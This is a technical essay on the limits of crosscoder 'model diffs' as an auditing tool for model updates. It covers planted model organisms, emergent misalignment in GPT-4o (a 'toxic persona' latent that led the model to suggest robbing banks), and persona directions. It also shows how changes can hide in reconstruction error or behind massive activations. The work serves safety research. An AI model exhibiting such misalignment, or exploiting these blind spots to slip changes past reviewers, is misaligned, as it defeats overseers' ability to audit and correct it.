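Even when a crosscoder has the right latent, a person may never read its description. In the run that Jiralerspong and Bricken analysed in most detail, 5,129 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 4,133 of Llama's were active and interpretable. That was too many to examine by hand, so they asked Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus to flag the important ones from short descriptions, and it flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The list people examine can therefore be short because the filter was strict, and it can omit a dangerous feature that was poorly described.

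### Behaviours that match no single latent

The sycophantic direction that Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred from Llama to Qwen was one of three persona directions, which each push the model towards a particular character. They computed each direction's cosine similarity with Llama's decoder vectors for all 131,072 latents.

| Persona | Highest similarity | What the closest latent responds to |
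|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | emotional first-person language from narcissistic characters |
| Evil | 0.35 | torture, sexual violence and sadism |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | formal, professional or technical writing |

Squaring the similarity gives the share of a direction's squared length that one latent can account for. That share is about 14% for the sycophantic persona, 13% for the evil one and 7% for the hallucinating one, so no single latent comes close to representing any of these behaviours.

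If an update made a model hallucinate more by strengthening such a direction, the change might spread across latents for formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists. Each latent would change slightly, and a reviewer would have little reason to look at any of them.

The dictionary may still capture these behaviours despite the low similarities. Two unrelated directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so even 0.26 is far above chance. Several latents together can also account for much more of a direction than one can. If the ten latents closest to the evil direction were at right angles to one another, they would account for about 73% of its squared length, but they probably overlap, which would make the true figure lower. The transfer to Qwen used only the ten closest shared latents, and it worked for all three personas.

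A latent can also control a behaviour without closely resembling a persona direction. Kassem and colleagues found a latent that strongly affected harmful behaviour in a Qwen model, but its similarity with the persona directions they tested was only about 0.17. These similarities don't measure how many changes a diff misses, because each persona direction comes from a single model rather than from a difference between two. The test does show that a behaviour can be present in the dictionary without having its own entry.

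### Ten models with planted behaviours

The most direct evidence on real models comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour so that they can test detection methods on them. Kassem and colleagues used ten, each paired with the model from which it was made:

- Six show emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The examples were risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice on extreme sports, and the researchers used a Llama and a Qwen model for each.
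- Two are Llama models trained on synthetic documents that contain false claims, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One is a Gemma model trained to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- One is a Qwen model that acquired a preference for cats from training on seemingly unrelated sequences of numbers.

Their method, the Delta-Crosscoder, reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared, a set written here as $I_\Delta$. It also adds a term to the loss:

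$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}\right) - \sum_{j \in I_\Delta} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{old}}\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

Like a dictionary trained on activation differences, this term concerns only what changed. It excludes the shared latents, so they can't absorb the change. To make changes easier to find, the researchers had each version answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both versions on all the answers. The fine-tuned version's answers are more likely than ordinary web text to show its new behaviour.

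For each organism, Kassem and colleagues examined the three non-shared latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if steering a latent and the texts that most activated it both linked it to the planted behaviour. They applied the same standard to the older methods.

| Method | Organisms recovered | Organisms missed |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | none |
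| Designated shared latents | 6 | three misaligned Llama models, cake baking |
| BatchTopK, $k = 200$ | 5 by name, 4 by the stated total | three misaligned Llama models, cake baking, Kansas vote |
| BatchTopK, $k = 400$ | 4 | three misaligned Llama models, cake baking, Kansas vote, cat preference |

Kassem and colleagues report the results for BatchTopK with $k = 200$ inconsistently. They name five organisms on which it succeeds, but later give the total as four. The table shows the misses that follow from the named list. On either count, BatchTopK succeeds on far fewer organisms than the Delta-Crosscoder.

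Kassem and colleagues also report "method-level false positives" of 0% for their method, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for both BatchTopK versions. They define these as cases in which a method fails to recover any relevant latent, so the percentages are miss rates. Their method does produce some false positives in the usual sense of entries that should not be on the list. In most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect on behaviour, so the other two would have been false leads.

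None of the older methods recovered the change in any of the three misaligned Llama models, which are among the model organisms that matter most for safety. On those models, BatchTopK with $k = 400$ explained 81.6% of the variance, slightly more than the Delta-Crosscoder's 80.1% to 80.5%, so a developer who judged the dictionaries by this usual quality score would have chosen the one that missed the change.

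The perfect result has some limits. Kassem and colleagues knew what they had planted, which makes the relevant latent easier to recognise. They partly addressed this by giving latents and steered answers to another language model, GPT-5.2, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without being told the subject. It got full marks for the word-guessing model, but for the cat preference it scored lower than was reported for a competing method in which an AI agent can question the fine-tuned model. The researchers also normally included some of the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, although leaving it out made little difference in the two settings where they tried this. They give no success count for the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, so these results do not show how it would have compared.

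### Latents that only look exclusive

A diff can also list features that have not changed. Minder and colleagues identified two ways an L1 crosscoder may label a concept exclusive to the new version when the old version has it too.

In complete shrinkage, the L1 penalty reduces a useful decoder vector to nothing. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on the tokens where it is active and adds a vector of length $c$ to the old version's activation. If the strength stays fixed, training chooses the decoder norm $n$ that minimises

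$$(c - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

The minimum is at $n = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of 2 in the new version gets a decoder norm of 1.8, while a contribution of 0.15 in the old version gets a norm of zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the new version, and the old version's weaker use of the concept becomes part of that version's reconstruction error.

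In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept separately for each version. One shared latent with strength $f$ and a decoder norm of 1 in each version adds $\lambda f(1 + 1) = 2\lambda f$ to the penalty. Two exclusive latents, each with norm 1 and the same strength, add the same total, $\lambda f + \lambda f$. The penalty therefore does not favour the shared latent, even though the pair makes it look as if the update removed one feature and added another. BatchTopK discourages such pairs because they use two of the limited number of active places.

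To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They take a supposedly exclusive latent's contribution to the new version and find the factor $\beta$ by which they must multiply it to fit some other quantity $y$ as closely as possible:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - y(x) \right\rVert^2$$

They do this for both versions and divide the old version's factor by the new one's. A ratio near zero means that the concept is almost absent from the old version's $y$. A high ratio is a sign of complete shrinkage if $y$ is the reconstruction error, and of latent decoupling if $y$ is the reconstruction.

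Minder and colleagues applied the test to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B and the version trained for chat. By decoder norms alone, their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat version. They counted a latent as specific to chat if its ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction, and most of the 3,176 failed. The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer exclusive latents, and most of them passed. To compare equal numbers, the researchers took its 3,176 highest-ranked latents and found more real differences among them than in the L1 list. The L1 list therefore included false differences and missed real ones that BatchTopK found.

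The method can add false entries and miss real ones in the same comparison, so the number of listed latents is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of real changes. Even if diffs tend to be too long, a short one would be especially reassuring only if the method never missed real changes. Switching from L1 to BatchTopK can also shorten the diff between the same two models.

Even with a careful test of exclusivity, some latents flagged as exclusive to one model don't correspond to a difference in what the models know. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated latents from one model to the other with a separately trained linear map, steered both models with them, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. A random sample of the latents with the highest exclusivity score included hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and installing software on Linux in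 Qwen. Both models can presumably discuss all these subjects. Many of the flagged safety latents, such as those for hacking or violence, also had close counterparts in the other model's exclusive set, and the models refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers speculate that the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

### Changes in how a feature is used

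An update can keep a feature but change when it is active. A latent has a single strength $f_j(x)$, so it cannot represent this change accurately.

Suppose the old and new versions both have a feature that triggers refusals, with the same direction and a contribution of length 1. The new version no longer activates it for a certain kind of dangerous request, so the correct strength on those requests is 1 for the old version and 0 for the new one. A shared latent must use one value for both. Without a penalty, the value with the smallest total squared error is 0.5, which gives each version a squared error of 0.25. The latent's decoder vectors still have equal norms and point the same way, so the diff lists it as shared and unchanged. If the dictionary has spare capacity, training may add a latent exclusive to the old version. The change will then look like a lost feature, even though the new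 version still activates the feature on other requests.

The second kind of error may be common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two versions they compared, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts on both sides. Their basic simulation did not produce this symmetry. When they then simulated features that existed in both models but were not always active together, those that were rarely active together appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers on both sides. They think this plausibly explains at least part of what they saw in real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar pattern of "mirror features" in their poor preliminary results with fine-tuned copies.

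Minder and colleagues cite several studies of fine-tuning which suggest that updates mostly adjust existing mechanisms, although they say conclusive evidence is still lacking. If updates do work this way, crosscoders are weakest on the most common kind of change.

Comparing only one layer, such as layer 13 in the Gemma comparison, can also miss changes. A model's activations at that layer depend only on the text and on the layers up to that point. If an update changes only later layers, both versions have exactly the same activations at layer 13 for every text, and even an ideal diff would be empty, however much the output had changed. Earlier studies cited by Minder and colleagues and by Kassem and colleagues found that fine-tuning often changes the later layers most. Comparing several layers would catch more of these changes, but it could still miss a difference in how the last part of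 the network turns activations into words.

### How much better methods help

Newer designs have already reduced some of these problems, and prominent differences seem hard to miss. The Communist Party latent appeared in every run, and again when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a different Chinese model with GPT-OSS-20B.

Developers can also repeat the comparison and combine the lists. If each run has an independent 40% chance of finding a feature, five runs will find it at least once 92% of the time. Repeating the comparison is practical for small models, since training one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders took about a day on a single graphics processor once they had collected the activations. But reviewers would have more false entries to check, and repetition helps little with a feature that the method almost always misses. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a feature, five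 runs will find it only about 5% of the time.

Whether the comparison lists a changed feature depends on how often the feature is active and how much it contributes to the activations, because training rewards both. Neither measures how harmful the feature is. A political theme that appears on thousands of web pages is easy to find, while a feature that matters only for a rare kind of request may be missed because it contributes almost nothing to the loss.

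A perfect score on ten organisms also leaves much uncertainty. Even if the ten were a random sample of the changes that updates make, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Ten successes therefore would not show that the diff catches at least 90% of dangerous changes, which the developer in the earlier example needed before dropping the ordinary tests. The ten were not a random sample, however. Researchers gave each organism a specific behaviour, and one or two latents usually accounted for most of the effect. An ordinary update may make many small changes at once, and the method's recall on such updates is unknown.

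## Changes hidden in the part of the activations left unexplained

When a crosscoder misses a changed feature, the change is still there in the activations. No latent accounts for it, so it ends up in the reconstruction error. Each version's activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, and subtracting the old version's sum from the new version's gives

$$h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}} = \left(\hat h^{\text{new}} - \hat h^{\text{old}}\right) + \left(\varepsilon^{\text{new}} - \varepsilon^{\text{old}}\right)$$

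This holds for every token and every dictionary, good or bad. In terms of latents, the difference of the reconstructions is

$$\hat h^{\text{new}} - \hat h^{\text{old}} = \sum_j f_j \left(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{old}}\right) + b^{\text{new}} - b^{\text{old}}$$

A feature-level diff describes only this sum. An exclusive latent contributes to the sum because one of its two decoder vectors is close to zero, and a shared latent contributes if its two vectors differ. The difference between the errors contains no latents, so the diff cannot describe it. If the versions differ only in their errors, the diff can be empty.

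When one version is a further-trained copy of the other, researchers can compute the total change in activations without a dictionary and check how much of it their feature diff covers.

### A change that barely moves the score

Suppose again that a model's activations have a total variance of 50, and that a crosscoder explains 82% of it. The mean squared error is then 9. An update changes the activations by 1% of the variance, so the mean squared length of the change is 0.5. Suppose also that the change is unrelated to the old activations and that the latents capture none of it. The new version's mean squared error is then 9.5 and its total variance 50.5, so

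$$\text{FVE}^{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{9.5}{50.5} \approx 0.81$$

The diff shows none of the update, and the headline score has dropped by about one point. If the update had changed the error vector's direction but not its length, the score would not have dropped. The missing change could also be large where it occurs, since a shift of length 7 on one token in 100 gives a mean squared length of about 0.5 across all tokens.

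A more useful score would measure the share of the difference that the dictionary explains:

$$\text{FDE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}) - (\hat h^{\text{new}} - \hat h^{\text{old}}) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}} \rVert^2}$$

In the example this score is 0, while the usual one is still 0.81.

The assumed 82% is realistic, since Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder and Dedicated Feature Crosscoder each explained 81.7% of the variance in their comparison of Llama and Qwen. The unexplained 18.3% is about 18 times the size of the update in the example. The two crosscoders also had nearly the same share of latents that never fire (5.6% and 5.0%) and nearly the same interpretability score (87.77% and 87.78%), yet one found several political features in Qwen where the other found a single broad one. We therefore can't tell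 from the usual scores which of two diffs is more complete. Llama and Qwen don't share an activation space, so nobody can simply subtract one model's activations from the other's, and the 81.7% figure only indicates how much a current crosscoder leaves out.

### Patching one part of the difference at a time

Minder and colleagues measured how much each part of the difference affects what a model writes. They used the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on 512 chats. The user requests came from an existing dataset, and the chat version had written the responses. As in the test described earlier, they replaced the chat version's activation at layer 13 with a substitute and measured the KL divergence of the model's new predictions from its normal ones.

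| Substitute at layer 13 | What it adds to the base activation |
|---|---|
| Base activation | nothing |
| Chat reconstruction plus base error | the difference of the reconstructions |
| Base reconstruction plus chat error | the difference of the errors |

Adding both differences would restore the chat version's own activation and bring the divergence to zero.

The difference of the reconstructions, which contains the contributions of all the latents, removed 59% of the divergence over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The researchers left out the first token to keep the comparison with another test fair. The difference of the errors did slightly better than the difference of the reconstructions over full responses, but more than twice as badly over tokens 2 to 10. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost the same results, although their lists of exclusive latents differ greatly.

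Two parts of one difference can each remove more than half of the divergence because, for small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between two sets of predictions. Covering half the distance therefore removes about three quarters of the divergence. The 59% doesn't mean that only 41% of the change was in the error.

A reviewer's list covers less than the full set of latents. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder that were most strongly associated with the chat version. The top half of these removed 50% of the divergence over the first nine tokens, and the bottom half removed 6%.

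The latents may do well at the start of a response because the first words come just after a marker token, where many of the latents are active. Chat models receive these special tokens to separate the user's turns from the model's, and 40% of the exclusive latents were active mainly on them. When the researchers used the chat version's full activation on the markers and the base activation everywhere else, the result was as good as with the top half of the latents, or slightly better.

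The results are less reassuring for long outputs. The average divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine tokens as over full responses, but in a response of 300 tokens, those nine would contribute only about a tenth of the total. The latents do much better than the error on the first nine tokens but slightly worse overall, so they must do worse on the later tokens. A diff is therefore a better guide to how the new version begins an answer, for example whether it refuses, than to what it writes over several pages.

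The experiment may understate the problem for long outputs, because the patched model only had to predict the next token of a response that the chat version had already written. If it wrote its own response, an early deviation could affect everything after it. On the other hand, turning a base model into a chat model is a much larger change than most updates, and Gemma 2 2B is a small model. Minder and colleagues say a key limitation is that the error still contains a lot of information about the chat version's behaviour.

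### Structure in the error

Earlier work had shown that reconstruction error is far from random. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest.

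The map predicted about half of the error vector from the activation, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. It would have predicted none of it if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. A similar map predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error. A dictionary's errors are therefore larger on particular kinds of token, which can largely be predicted from the activation.

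Engels and colleagues infer that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large subspaces, or sets of directions. In such a subspace, the error nearly equals the activation, so any change an update makes there goes almost entirely into the difference between the errors, as in the worked example.

The linearly predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, probably because larger ones learn features that smaller ones lack. But in the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was held fixed. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

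Engels and colleagues also trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. They conclude that the unpredictable part probably doesn't consist of ordinary features that don't yet have a latent. If they are right, a diff would miss some changes however large the dictionary became. Their experiments used dictionaries for single models, so they don't show how large this part is for crosscoders.

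### Scores inflated by massive activations

The fraction of variance explained can also be misleadingly high. In many language models, a few numbers in the activation become enormous on a few tokens, such as the first token of a text. These massive activations depend little on the input, and they cause later tokens to attend to the positions where they occur. They can also put nearly all the variance along one direction, the first principal component.

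A dictionary that reproduces this direction gets a high score however badly it reproduces everything else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect by scoring the two parts separately. They call the variance outside the dominant direction content variance. If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the total variance, and $U$ is the fraction of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained, then

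$$U_{\text{total}} = w\, U_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\, U_{\text{content}}$$

Their dictionaries reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{dominant}}$ is close to zero and

$$U_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w}$$

For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and $U_{\text{total}}$ is 0.00037. Dividing $U_{\text{total}}$ by $1 - w$, which is 0.00112, shows that the dictionary leaves 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, even though it explains 99.96% of the total variance.

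| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |

The Qwen dictionary ranks best of the five by the usual score but worst by content variance, while the Gemma dictionary goes from worst to second best.

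Suppose an update changed Qwen's activations by 1% of the content variance, and the whole change went into the error. The unexplained share of the total variance would rise by about 0.00001, and the score would still round to 99.96%. A change ten times larger would lower the score to 99.95%.

Not every dictionary has this problem. In three published collections, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share was only 2% to 5% higher for content than overall, but in Google's Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as high. In Qwen's own collection it was about 99 times as high until Delisle and Tan removed the most extreme activations, as Qwen's developers had done in training. It was then only about 3% higher. So the result depends heavily on which tokens the developer counts and whether the activations are normalised first.

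Jiralerspong and Bricken's explained variance of 0.817 is too low to be inflated as much as in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the difference was 890 times. If half of the variance lay along a dominant direction that their crosscoder reproduced perfectly, about 37% of the other half would be unexplained, which is twice the 18.3% unexplained overall.

Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, one from step 71,000 and one from the end of training. The crosscoders left 35.6% of the content variance unexplained. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 for the relative decoder norm, the version that keeps a fixed number of latents per token had no latents exclusive to either checkpoint. A developer who looked only for exclusive latents would have concluded that nothing changed in the second half of training.

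As a control, crosscoders trained on two identical copies of one model's activations left 36.6% of the content variance unexplained. The score was about the same whether or not the two models differed, so it isn't evidence of how much an update changed the model.

When Delisle and Tan used an L1 penalty, the share of latents exclusive to one of the two checkpoints depended on the penalty's strength. About 14% were exclusive with the weakest penalty they tried, though thousands of latents were then active on each token. About 0.1% were exclusive with the strongest.

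To correct for massive activations, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For the two Pythia checkpoints, this lowered the unexplained content variance from 35.6% to 28.3%. It also made the results more stable across random seeds. Of the 50 latents that mattered most for the reconstruction, 93% reappeared in a crosscoder trained with another seed, compared with less than 3% without the correction. The correction makes the score less misleading, but much of the content is still unexplained, and changes can be hidden there.

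Other standard scores can mislead too. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

### Noise, or errors that cancel

None of this proves that the important changes in an update are in the unexplained part of the activations. A developer could reply that this part is noise, or that it does not affect the model's later layers.

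This reply is hard to defend for the error as a whole. When Delisle and Tan replaced Llama-3.1-8B's activations with their reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.089, so the model gave the correct next token about 9% less probability on average (geometric mean). Engels and colleagues added either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to its size. The later layers therefore use both parts, including the unpredictable one, which looks less like a set of features.

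The reply is more plausible if it is about the difference between the two versions' errors. Each version may have a large error, but if the errors are nearly the same, they mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This is quite likely after a light update, because most of the model stays the same.

The errors would have to match very closely, though. In the worked example each version has a mean squared error of about 9. If the correlation between the two errors is $\rho$, their mean squared difference is about

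$$9 + 9 - 2 \times 9\rho = 18(1 - \rho)$$

With a correlation of 0.97, the difference between the errors is 0.54, slightly more than the entire update. The correlation would have to be above 0.997 to keep that difference below a tenth of the update.

A developer who makes this reply should therefore directly measure the difference between the two versions' errors. They should also run the new version with its own reconstruction and the old version's error, and show that its predictions hardly change, including late in long responses. In the Gemma experiment, this substitution left 41% of the divergence. The result might be much better for a small update, but the developer would have to show that. Even then, it would hold only on average and only for the inputs tested.

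### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A dictionary trained on the activation difference itself, one of the designs introduced earlier, avoids part of the problem. With strengths $g_j$, directions $u_j$ and a constant $c$, the dictionary rewrites the difference as

$$h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}} = \sum_j g_j\, u_j + c + \varepsilon^{\Delta}$$

Taking the difference between the two versions' activations cancels errors common to both, and the usual score then measures how much of the change the dictionary explains. In the worked example, a dictionary that explains 82% of the difference misses 18% of 0.5, or 0.09, whereas a crosscoder with the same score could miss the full 0.5. The extra loss term in the Delta-Crosscoder has a similar purpose.

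Jacob and Santiago tried this approach in a two-week project for a research training programme. They trained a dictionary of about 18,000 latents on the difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the same models and layer that Minder and colleagues used. To find the latents that matter, they picked a token where the two versions' predictions diverged strongly. For each latent, they calculated how quickly the divergence would fall if they added a little of its direction to the base version's activation, and they chose the latent with the fastest fall.

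In one example, a user made an inappropriate request. At one point in the answer, the base version gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99, while the chat version continued with "you" as part of a refusal. Adding the chosen latent's direction made the base version predict "you" with probability 0.9 and halved the divergence at that token.

The method can also find behaviour that an update suppresses. Jacob and Santiago combined the base version's layers up to layer 13 with the chat version's later layers, and gave this hybrid a friendly greeting to complete. It continued "any questions" with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Steering it with one of the latents reduced this to 2%. Subtracting another latent stopped the chat version from playing a character, and adding it made the model comply with an odd role-play request that it would otherwise refuse.

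Jacob and Santiago call their findings preliminary. They give examples of latents that have a clear effect, but don't report what share of the difference the whole dictionary explains. A developer would need that figure to argue that a short list of changed features leaves little out.

A high figure could still be misleading if the update affected the massive activations. Suppose an update scaled Qwen's activations up by 1% along the dominant direction and separately changed the rest by 1% of the content variance. The scaling would add 0.01² × 0.99888, or about 0.0001 of the total variance, and the content change would add 0.01 × 0.00112, or about 0.000011. A dictionary that captured only the scaling would explain about 90% of the difference but miss the entire content change. The developer would also need to report the share explained outside the dominant direction.

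They would also need to repeat the patching test with this dictionary, by adding the reconstructed difference to the old version's activations and checking whether the predictions match the new version's throughout long responses. If they don't match, the remaining error $\varepsilon^{\Delta}$ contains changes that affect the output but that no latent on the list describes.

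## How one direction can control a large behaviour

The second premise, that few changed features mean little changed behaviour, can refer to the number of changed features or to how far they moved the activations. The experimental evidence is much stronger against the first version, but a small movement in the activations can also have a large effect on behaviour.

### Sensitivity and displacement

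A model's later layers turn the activation $h$ into an output. Let $m(h)$ be one measure of that output, such as the log-odds of refusing a request: the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. If an update moves the activation by a small vector $\Delta h$, the measure changes by about

$$\Delta m \approx \nabla m \cdot \Delta h = \lVert \nabla m \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta$$

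The gradient $\nabla m$ points in the direction in which $m$ rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The angle between the gradient and the displacement $\Delta h$ is $\theta$. A diff that reports how far the activations moved gives only $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and an update moves it by 5 along one direction. The squared length of this change is 5²/100², or 0.25%, of the activation's squared length. If each unit of movement lowers the log-odds of refusing by 0.8, the update lowers them by 4. Log-odds that started at 2 would end at −2, and the probability of refusing would fall from 0.88 to 0.12.

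A movement of the same length in a random direction would have almost no effect. Suppose the steepest slope is 0.8 logits per unit. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/64, so a movement of 5 changes the log-odds by about 0.06. This changes the probability of refusing from 0.881 to about 0.874 or 0.887. To match the first update, a random movement would need a length of about 320, more than three times the length of the activation.

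Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on its examples, so it tends to move activations in directions that strongly affect the relevant outputs. This makes small movements riskier than random ones of the same size, which would nearly always be harmless. If the examples reward compliance with bad requests, the direction that controls refusal will be among the first along which training moves activations.

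Small movements can also add up. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of 8, and three successive releases each move the activation by 5 in the same direction.

| Version | Log-odds of refusing | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.9997 |
| First update | 4 | 0.982 |
| Second update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third update | −4 | 0.018 |

Each diff against the previous version shows a shift of the same size. After the first update, a test of 30 dangerous requests would more likely than not find no failures.

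Experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, confirm that the model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, but the difference is easy to overstate. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares random directions with the differences between pairs of real activations, which should be combinations of feature directions. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed significantly faster along the real differences. However, according to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), this kind of effect may come mainly from subtracting the original activation, which alters the output a lot by itself. Without that subtraction, random directions matched to the spread of real activations still had more effect than completely random ones.

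The slope also holds only for small movements. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that when researchers gradually replaced one activation with another, the KL divergence stayed low at first and rose sharply only once they had replaced more than 40% of the original. Part of this sharp rise may come from the KL divergence itself, since a similar rise appeared when they changed the activation just before the output. Still, GPT-2's output seems to change little under large movements in many directions, which gives the premise some support. This does not help a developer whose update has moved the activations in one of the sensitive directions.

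A small change in next-token probabilities does not prove a small change in behaviour either. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers steered GPT-2-XL with a vector for anger and with a random vector of the same length. The random vector shifted the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but it left the character of the text unchanged. A developer who ranked the two changes by their effect on the probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the random vector mattered more.

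### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best-known case of one direction controlling a broad behaviour comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study of how emergent misalignment arises. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect answers in one of eight fields, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

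To find out what had changed inside these models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They had trained it on the GPT-4o base model, before any chat training or fine-tuning, and they did not retrain it for the comparison. They could therefore not discover new features with it, only measure how much more active the existing latents became. They did this in four steps:

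1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each latent's average activity had risen.
2. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they then chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
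4. They selected the ten latents with the strongest control over misalignment, and confirmed that subtracting them reduced it in the fine-tuned models.

The most effective latent was #10, which the researchers called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is strongly active on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. When the researchers added it to the original GPT-4o, the model answered harmless questions like a comically evil character. For example, when offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the set they examined.

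The persona latent existed before the fine-tuning. The original GPT-4o changed its behaviour when the researchers added the latent's direction, so its later layers already responded to that direction. Fine-tuning only had to make the latent more active. A diff that counted new features could therefore report zero for an update that made the model recommend crimes. The study shows that misalignment on this scale doesn't require new features, but it can't show that fine-tuning creates none, because the dictionary was fixed and couldn't include new ones.

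Each latent's number is its rank by increase in activity. The ten that best controlled misalignment had ranks 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. A reviewer who looked only at the nine latents whose activity rose most would have missed all ten. Activity is a rough measure of displacement, but the size of a change was a poor guide to its effect on misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning would strengthen this latent. They steered the original model with it and measured the loss on each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad advice therefore rewards the model for activating the persona, and the persona's other behaviours appear as well. Reinforcement learning, which gives each answer only a score, also produced broad misalignment. The researchers take this as a sign that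 such misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Later work on Qwen models helps explain why the effect is so broad. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning moved the activations on unrelated test questions in directions similar to those on the training questions. The activations from before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in later alignment scores. How an update affects the model's response to a question therefore depends partly on structure the model already had, which a list of changes omits.

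Some internal changes came well before any visible change in behaviour. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the persona latent was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. As in the example of the three releases, an early test could miss a shift that later training would continue.

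### Political and copyright features

Steering with the political and copyright features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found can also change how the models behave. In Qwen, steering with the Communist Party feature increases or decreases censorship and support for the government's position on sensitive Chinese topics. Adding Llama's American-exceptionalism feature makes the model assert that America is superior, but Jiralerspong and Bricken saw no interpretable effect when they subtracted it. Steering with the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B can turn refusals on or off. Earlier work had also found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests.

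Each of these features is a single entry in its dictionary, and the number of changed features is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. For example, removing the American-exceptionalism latent might have no visible effect, while strengthening it could change the model's political answers, but either update would add one entry to the list of changed features.

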